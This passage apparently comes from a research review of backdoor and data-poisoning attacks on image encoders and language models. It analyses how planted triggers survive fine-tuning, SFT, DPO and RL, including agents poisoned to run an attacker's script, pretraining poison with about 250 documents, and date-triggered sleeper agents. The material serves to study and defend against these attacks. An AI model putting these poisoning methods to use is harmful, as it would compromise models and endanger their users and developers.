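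| FAB | 97.4% | 58.34% | 22.4% | 17.93% |
| Latent Backdoor | 50.7% | 1.89% | 2.3% | 0.14% |

FAB was the best earlier targeted method on UC Merced, but it trailed Poison-then-Hide by almost 70 points. FAB and Hibernated Backdoor had already failed to survive full fine-tuning on separate samples of RESISC, where the attacker had data from the right distribution, so the change of dataset does not explain that gap. On tissue images, where all three attacks survived fine-tuning, the change of hospital weakened them all. Their flip rates there are fairly close, with error margins of 12 to 18 points.

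The 87.46% figure is somewhat uncertain. Its margin over five runs is only 1.6 points, but the corresponding ordinary success rate was 94.11% in one set of five runs and averaged 85.84%, with a margin of 14 points, in a set of ten.

The two measures are also hard to reconcile for CLIP, which had an ordinary success rate of 61% and a flip rate of 49% on UC Merced. If the classes are equally common, the gap would require CLIP to have misclassified more images without a trigger as parking lots than it misclassified in total. The two columns may therefore come from different runs.

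The encoder mattered as much as the dataset. On UC Merced, the flip rate was 40% for DINOv2, an encoder pretrained without labels, and more than twice that for ResNet-50. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP is harder to backdoor because its representations change more during clean fine-tuning.

A more gradual test added increasing amounts of noise to the UC Merced images and measured ordinary accuracy and the ordinary success rate.

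| Strength of noise | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 93.9% |
| 0.02 | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 84.2% | 78.2% |
| 0.10 | 74.1% | 36.3% |
| 0.20 | 50.8% | 4.0% |

The backdoor still worked under mild noise, but as the noise increased, it failed much faster than the ordinary task did. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the noise is measured on the same scale, a strength of 0.10 is about three times the trigger's largest change, so the noise may mask the trigger.

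### From house numbers to handwritten digits

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. Both have the same ten classes, and a given digit has the same label in each, so the difference between them is covariate shift. Jin and colleagues used "2" as the target class and tested five backdoored encoders with a smaller network, ResNet-18.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Clean accuracy | Share classified as 2 without trigger | Share classified as 2 with trigger | Flip rate |
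|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN | 97.37% | 15.83% | 54.10% | 45.22% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 89.18% | 10.50% | 11.55% | 1.07% |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.39% | 10.32% | 10.37% | 0.04% |

The last row shows a complete failure. The ordinary success rate of about 10% is just the share of handwritten digits that the model classifies as 2 anyway.

The victim's fine-tuned model has 99.39% accuracy on the new task, so it recognises handwritten 2s, the class the attacker wanted. Poor learning of the new task therefore does not explain why the trigger no longer makes the model predict "2".

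The models in the first two rows have the same weights, but they respond to the trigger on 45% of eligible house numbers and 1% of eligible handwritten digits. Changing the images is therefore enough to disable the trigger, even when no further training has overwritten the backdoor. These models still classify 89% of handwritten digits correctly, so the ability to read digits transferred far better than the backdoor did.

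The 0.04% figure is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on MNIST may have overwritten the association or failed to activate it, or the association may still exist but not respond to handwritten digits. Testing the MNIST-tuned models on triggered house numbers would help distinguish these possibilities, but Jin and colleagues do not report doing this.

They also do not explain why the trigger fails on MNIST. The digits' black background may be one reason. If the software keeps pixel values within the valid range, it cannot darken a black pixel or brighten a white one, so part of the faint pattern would disappear. The network may also have learned to recognise the pattern only against the textures of street photographs, much as the vision-language model had associated its patch with a painting style.

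The SVHN figure is a weak reference point because the victim's fine-tuning data included the images the attacker had used for poisoning. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and use the row only to show that the backdoor was active. However, their main SVHN result, which they describe as free of overlap and averaged over ten target digits, has the same mean accuracy and success rate to two decimals. Its error margins differ from those in the boundary test by about the factor that separates two common ways of computing a 95% interval, so the two results probably describe the same five runs. This does not affect the comparison between the first two rows, since both use the same models.

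### Learning the ordinary task along with the backdoor

During poisoning, a ResNet-50 encoder learned the backdoor much sooner than the ordinary aerial-image task. The backdoor's success rate passed 90% while the encoder's clean accuracy was still near 20%. Jin and colleagues saved copies of the encoder at different stages so that they would have about equally strong backdoors but different clean accuracy. They then fine-tuned these copies.

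Copies with higher ordinary accuracy tended to keep a stronger backdoor after fine-tuning (r = 0.541). A linear relationship with accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation in the backdoor's success after fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that joint training makes the backdoor use the same features as the ordinary task, and fine-tuning preserves those features. But the copies with higher accuracy had also trained for longer, which may have strengthened the backdoor in ways that its success rate before fine-tuning did not show.

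For other methods, high ordinary accuracy was not enough for the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% accuracy on the aerial task during poisoning, but its success rate after fine-tuning was only 12%. Among its saved copies, higher accuracy went with slightly lower success (r = −0.457). Survival also depended on the trigger. The encoder could learn random noise, a wave pattern or the latent backdoor's trigger during poisoning, but fine-tuning largely erased all three. The optimised trigger survived.

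The optimised trigger performs well, but the attacker designs it to fool clean models after fine-tuning. It might therefore work to some extent even on a victim's model that started from an untampered encoder, as GFM-BA's triggers did on graphs. Jin and colleagues do not report testing the trigger on such a model. The differences between the saved copies suggest that poisoning the encoder contributes to the trigger's performance, but they do not show how much.

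### How a mismatch can grow during fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the victim's fine-tuning can depart from the attacker's simulation. In simplified notation, it is

distance after T steps ≤ (1 + a)^T × starting distance + m × ((1 + a)^T − 1)/a

The distance is between the weights of the two models. The mismatch m is the largest difference between one training step on the victim's data and one on the attacker's data, starting from the same weights. The number a limits how much an existing distance can grow in one step. The backdoor is certain to work if the target class's lead in the simulated model is larger than any change this distance could cause.

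Suppose the models start with the same weights and both m and a are 0.001. After 1,000 steps, the distance between the models is at most about 1.7. After 10,000 steps, the bound is about 22,000, although the mismatch per step has not changed. The bound therefore becomes useless if fine-tuning goes on long enough, even when the attacker's data are quite similar to the victim's. A large bound doesn't show that the backdoor will fail, and Jin and colleagues say that the theory does not explain how fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor.

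### What the attacker must know in advance

The attacker has to anticipate the kind of task and a class that will mean the same thing in the victim's data. For the aerial images, the attacker has to know that the victim will classify scenes from above and that one class will be "parking lot". Jin and colleagues do not claim that the backdoor transfers to unrelated tasks, and the digit experiment shows that even the right task and class are not always enough for it to transfer.

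The amount of data matters much less. On SVHN, an attacker with 3,000 images succeeded 55% of the time, although the victim had about 200 times as many. With 73,000 images, the rate was 52%.

Having some of the same images as the victim can even work against the attacker. In a test on RESISC, Jin and colleagues gave the victim clean, correctly labelled versions of images that the attacker had poisoned. The flip rate was 99.6% when the victim had none of these images, 46% with a quarter of them and 0% with all of them. Results varied greatly between runs when the victim had a quarter or half of the images. This resembles FAB's failure on Alpaca because in both cases the victim's data directly contradicted what the attacker had taught the model.

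### An attack without data like the victim's

In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the attacker has data resembling the victim's. Their attack also simulates fine-tuning while adjusting the model and the trigger, but uses only ImageNet. They argue that fine-tuning changes a model in partly predictable ways whatever the data, and that a concept such as "dog" has a similar representation across datasets.

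They tested the attack with CLIP on five collections of photographs. The table compares it with BadNets, whose success they measured before and after the user's fine-tuning. The fourth column gives results for an attacker who had images from the same collection as the user, but of different classes.

| User's dataset | BadNets from ImageNet, before | BadNets from ImageNet, after | BadNets from same collection, after | Dormant Backdoor from ImageNet, after |
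|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.2% | 4.5% | 78.5% | 99.2% |
| Flowers102 | 99.5% | 20.6% | 69.0% | 99.2% |
| Food101 | 99.8% | 40.2% | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| OxfordPets | 99.4% | 57.0% | 78.8% | 99.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9% | 63.6% | 82.9% | 99.7% |

BadNets failed differently here than Poison-then-Hide did on MNIST. Its trigger worked on the new photographs at first but lost its effect during fine-tuning. The trigger weakened more when the attacker had used ImageNet than when they had used the user's own collection. Distribution shift can therefore make a backdoor easier to overwrite even when the trigger works initially.

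Dormant Backdoor has higher success rates than Poison-then-Hide, but its tests were easier for the attacker. The user had only 16 examples per class and adapted the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. BadCLIP, an earlier attack on CLIP that does not simulate fine-tuning, still succeeded 74% to 98% of the time after the same adaptation. But LoRA does not always make the test easier. In a single run by Jin and colleagues on SVHN, Poison-then-Hide succeeded 55% of the time with LoRA, about the same as with full fine-tuning.

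Li and colleagues report one result for full fine-tuning, a success rate of 96.5%. The attacker in that test seems to have had other classes from Caltech101, because the default scores in the same comparison match the Caltech101 scores for that setting. The result therefore doesn't seem to show whether the attack survives full fine-tuning when the attacker has only ImageNet.

The paper reports ordinary success rates instead of flip rates. This makes little difference for datasets with dozens or hundreds of classes, where few images belong to the target class. A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't explain how an attack prepared only on ImageNet can aim at the target class, which was the first class of each dataset. An attacker who knows nothing about the user's task would not know which class that is.

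The five datasets are also closer to the attacker's data than those in the hardest cases for Poison-then-Hide. ImageNet contains many photographs of animals, food and everyday objects. Li and colleagues did not test tissue slides, aerial images or a shift as large as the one from house numbers to handwriting.

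## Language models poisoned in pretraining and then trained to follow instructions

The image and graph models discussed so far usually go through one round of adaptation. Language models that serve as chatbots or agents go through several, together called post-training, and the objective changes. After pretraining the model to continue web text, developers train it to imitate good answers, and then to produce answers that people prefer or that pass automatic tests. A backdoor from the web text has to survive all of these rounds, although the later data almost never contains its trigger.

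### What each objective does to a planted behaviour

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of each text:

loss = −average log(probability of the actual next token)

If the attacker's documents contain gibberish after a certain string, lowering this loss makes gibberish more likely after that string.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same formula as pretraining to examples of requests and good answers, and usually counts only the tokens in the answers. SFT therefore differs from pretraining mainly in its data and format.

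Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the formula too. Each example has one request and two answers, and people preferred one of the answers. Let G be an answer's log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the model from before DPO. Then

loss = −log σ(β × (G of preferred answer − G of rejected answer))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a strength proportional to σ(−β × difference in G). If β is 0.2, this factor is 0.5 at the start and about 0.02 once the difference reaches 20. Pairs that the model has already learned hardly change its weights.

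In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a program or another model scores them. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same request, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

If the trigger never appears in the later data, none of these losses has a term for the model's response to it. Training can change that response only by changing weights the model uses for both triggered and ordinary inputs, so the outcome depends on gradient conflict, as it did for text classifiers. RL acts directly on the behaviour only if the model happens to produce it during training, making it less likely if it scores badly and more likely if it scores well.

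### Four behaviours in one token out of a thousand

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to pretrain language models on poisoned data and follow the effects through SFT and DPO. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from a public dataset. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens came from the attacker.

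Zhang and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents as chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots. These all differed from the format they used in post-training. The attacker therefore knows that the model will become a chatbot, but not which format its conversations will use.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: answer with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
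| Context extraction: repeat the prompt, which may be private | Yes | More text leaked than with a hand-written attack on clean models, except in the smallest model |
| Jailbreak: comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation: favour one product or a false claim | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Belief manipulation affects everyone who asks about the topic, so it isn't a backdoor. The attack succeeded if the model gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted, such as one preferring HP printers to Epson printers, than to the opposite answer.

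Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if they could still measure it after post-training, which is a fairly low bar. For the models before post-training, they report only sample outputs, because most of the attacks are hard to measure in a model that has not yet learned to chat. The experiments therefore show what remained after post-training, but not how much post-training removed.

For denial of service, they also tried lower poisoning rates. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still had a clear effect at 0.001%, or one million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

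### Why the jailbreak may have failed

One explanation is that safety training directly opposes the jailbreak. Training the model to refuse harmful requests will tend to make it refuse the same requests when a short trigger string is added. By contrast, post-training data probably contain few comparisons of printer brands, so they would do little to correct a planted preference.

This can't be the whole explanation, because SFT also works against the gibberish by training the model to answer ordinary requests well. The triggered inputs in the denial-of-service test were ordinary requests with a string added, and the model still answered them with gibberish after SFT.

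The jailbreak and gibberish behaviours also differ in what the model can learn from the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a model without safety training is expected to continue harmful text with more harmful text. If the model would comply with a harmful request anyway, the trigger does little to help it predict what comes next, so pretraining does little to link the trigger to compliance. The gibberish trigger, however, precedes a complete change in the text. The jailbreak may therefore have been a weak association from the start.

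Another reason Zhang and colleagues suggest is that their models may not have been capable enough to write coherent harmful answers. With the trigger, the model poisoned for jailbreaking often produced confused text, unlike the clean model. Safety training prevented the result the attacker wanted but evidently had not erased the trigger's effect.

Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning that directly opposed a different behaviour. They poisoned Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 German questions with English answers. These examples opposed the German output rather than the trigger, but the attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction tuning on 52,000 examples.

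*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) may help explain this result. It compared the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter for a language-switching trigger with those that matter for ordinary text in the same language. Of all the heads in the two groups combined, 18% to 43% belonged to both. Training that changes how a model chooses its language could therefore also change its response to the trigger.

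Developers who know a backdoor's trigger can counter the backdoor more directly. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored agents on triggered inputs with harmless responses. The harmful action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs, and its success rate was 1% to 2% in the other three. Some models still detected the trigger but no longer acted on it.

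Developers who do not know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor of their own and then remove the second one. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, this left the original backdoor with a success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. But the attacker had planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, and backdoors planted during pretraining might respond differently.

### A near-constant number of documents

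Souly and colleagues also asked how much poison an attacker needs as models and datasets grow. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice as many tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Training every combination three times produced 72 models.

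The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The attack counted as a success if it increased the output's perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase at the end of training exceeded 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no less effective on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than 20 times smaller.

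This undermines a common argument that dilution protects large datasets. An attacker who needs 250 documents can write the same number however large the dataset becomes, whereas one who needed 0.1% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would have to write 10 billion tokens. A larger dataset also probably offers more places to put the poisoned documents.

The result can be consistent with the bound from learning theory that divides by the poisoned share ρ. The numerator of that bound includes the model's average distance from the ideal predictor, which shrinks with more data. If that distance is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, the size cancels out and only the number of poisoned examples matters. The bound applies to binary classifiers, so for language models this argument is only an analogy.

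The count of 250 applies only to one simple behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion weights, at the end of pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) reports a larger example, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless language-switching triggers. In a model with 24 billion weights, the triggers worked at least 99% of the time after training on trillions of tokens. But the developers used 25,600 samples per trigger, about a hundred times as many, so this does not test whether 250 would have been enough.

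The count also includes only documents that reach the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much planted content remains after web crawling and filtering. They conclude that an attacker can poison the data through public discussion pages. But an attacker may have to post many more documents than end up in the training set.

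### Clean data after the poison

Clean data mixed in with the poison made little difference in these experiments, but clean data after it did. When an attacker's 250 documents are at random positions, on average only 0.4% of pretraining remains after the last one. For the model with 13 billion weights, that is about one billion tokens of clean data. Post-training comes entirely after the poison, so a backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may not survive post-training.

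Souly and colleagues measured the effect of later data by continuing to train poisoned Pythia models on clean web text. They created the language-switching backdoor with three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and each version reached a success rate of nearly 100%. The success rates then fell slowly, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The initial success rate and the early decline can therefore be a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

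In another test, the researchers poisoned five entire batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch training run, then finished the run on clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In a decline of this kind, going from 100 to 1,000 steps removes about as much as going from 10 to 100, so each further reduction would take developers more clean training.

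In fine-tuning, clean data also weakened the backdoor more when it came after the poison than when it was mixed in. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the poison spread evenly, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate. When all the poison came first, about 100,000 harmless examples afterwards reduced the rate to nearly zero. Those examples contained no harmful requests, so long training can remove a jailbreak backdoor without directly countering it.

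### Backdoored agents after the full pipeline

Souly and colleagues left open whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), using agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then applied SFT, DPO and GRPO using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

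They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic.

They also compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary documents, such as notes on a software change, that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact.

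The table gives the largest model's success rates when declarations made up 0.1% of its pretraining data. Under the 32-try measure, a request is a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 answers.

| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, one try | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| File path, 32 tries | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
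| Rare string, one try | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, 32 tries | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the rate of 92.7%, but the attacker's chance on a single attempt was 50.9%. With the rare string, the backdoor evidently worked repeatedly on a few requests and hardly ever on the rest. If every answer had had the same 1.8% chance of containing the command, about 44% of requests would have produced it at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

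Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the backdoor far more effective, the opposite of what happened to most image classifiers. The pretrained model had never seen the agent's conversation format, so it could not yet use what it had learned about the trigger. SFT taught it the format and how to type commands. An attacker who tested the backdoor just after pretraining would therefore have greatly underestimated its final success rate.

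DPO made almost no difference, but it was also much shorter than SFT. The reported settings imply about 11,000 steps of SFT and 220 of DPO, and DPO's learning rate was 40 times lower. The experiment therefore does not show that preference training leaves backdoors intact in general.

Demonstrations did much worse than declarations. With the file path as the trigger, the final 32-try rate was 3.2% for demonstrations and 92.7% for declarations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response pattern, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches a belief that the agent can apply in an unfamiliar format. This is plausible, but the declarations may also have benefited from coming in 50 writing styles, compared with only 20 for the demonstrations. Variety also helped when researchers mixed picture styles for a vision-language model.

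The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because they were tested on different requests. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a remote script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as checking files, and Hu and colleagues had removed requests to download or install anything. The attack may have worked better with file paths because the command suited the request. Clean models never produced the command with either trigger.

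The success rate rose with model size. With the file path, the final 32-try rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. Results varied between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle model.

The near-constant count of 250 documents doesn't hold for this attack. In a single run of the largest model with the rare string, reducing the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005% of the data cut the final 32-try rate from 20% to 1.4%. Even the lower amount was 2,500 documents, ten times what Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. A more complex behaviour may need more documents, and post-training may remove more of it.

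### Reinforcement learning on clean tasks

GRPO changed the success rates in the table by less than four points. Zhan and colleagues found a similar result in models that fix software, although the attacker had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning. After clean SFT, 150 steps of RL changed the remaining success rate by at most one point in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights.

In another test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's figure rose from 6% to 12% after RL. Each percentage comes from 100 inputs, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

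One would expect these small changes if the trigger is absent from the RL tasks, because the model would then not produce the planted behaviour and RL would neither reward nor punish it. The result could be quite different if the behaviour appeared and helped the model get a high score.

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned SFT examples to teach a model to send questions to the attacker's server, which returned correct answers. After SFT, the model did this at most 0.2% of the time. They then ran GRPO on clean tasks without changing the data or the scoring.

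Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard question, and only the one that used the server is correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.125. GRPO raises the probability of the answer that used the server, because it scored 0.875 above the average, and lowers the probability of the other seven. The model then uses the server more often, which gives GRPO more chances to reward that behavior.

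Qwen3-8B never called the server on the training tasks in the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it did so almost every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98%. The behaviour had no trigger in this version of the experiment, so it wasn't strictly a backdoor.

In a second version, the trigger was an instruction to answer with a single letter, which is common in public multiple-choice datasets. An attacker can therefore choose a trigger that is likely to occur in the later data without having seen it. On new questions with the trigger, the rate of calls rose from about 1% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and from near zero to 73% in Haiku. Without the trigger, the rate was zero in Qwen3-8B and about 7% in Haiku.

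Distribution shift still limited the effect. In the version without a trigger, the models used the server on nearly all training tasks but on only about 20% (Qwen3-8B) and 13% (Haiku) of questions from other datasets. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited variety of the RL tasks.

The attack also needs enough poison in the SFT data. When only 2% of the SFT examples contained the poison, 600 steps of RL did not amplify the behaviour. GRPO can reward only what the model does, and the model probably called the server too rarely for RL to reinforce it. The training environment must also have internet access, and the server must stay online throughout training.

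When the server's answers included an advertisement with an instruction to copy it, Haiku refused, but the attack still made it send questions to the server. Safety training had apparently trained it to resist obvious manipulation, while asking an outside source for help looked like ordinary tool use.

### A change in time as the trigger

In all these cases, the attacker has to overcome a difference between training and later use. An attacker can also use such a difference as the trigger. Time is a convenient choice, because people always use a model after its training data were collected.

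Text from the web changes steadily over the years. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models do worse on text further in time from their training data. Performance drops more on text newer than the training data than on older text, and deployment always involves newer text.

The simplest version of such a backdoor is triggered by a date stated in the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour did not reliably remove the backdoor. A developer could find it by changing the year in a test prompt, but only if they thought to try that.

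Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, used a trigger that doesn't state the date. They first tested whether language models can tell past events from events after their training data end, and found that simple classifiers using the models' internal activations could do so with about 90% accuracy. They then fine-tuned models to show a planted behaviour for news headlines from after that point and to behave normally for older headlines.

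Like the sticker on the stop sign, this trigger is missing from held-out data from the same period as the training data. But it appears in ordinary use as new events occur, without any action by the attacker.

Price and colleagues found that fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against these headline-triggered backdoors and less well against backdoors with a simple fixed trigger. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. One possible reason is that recognising a future event depends on many weights together, which further training can easily disturb, while a fixed string is easy to recognise.

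The attacker also needs the backdoor to transfer from the headlines used for poisoning, which are new to the model but known to the attacker, to events that nobody knows about yet. Developers who later train the model on newer text could make some of those events familiar to it, which might delay the backdoor's activation.
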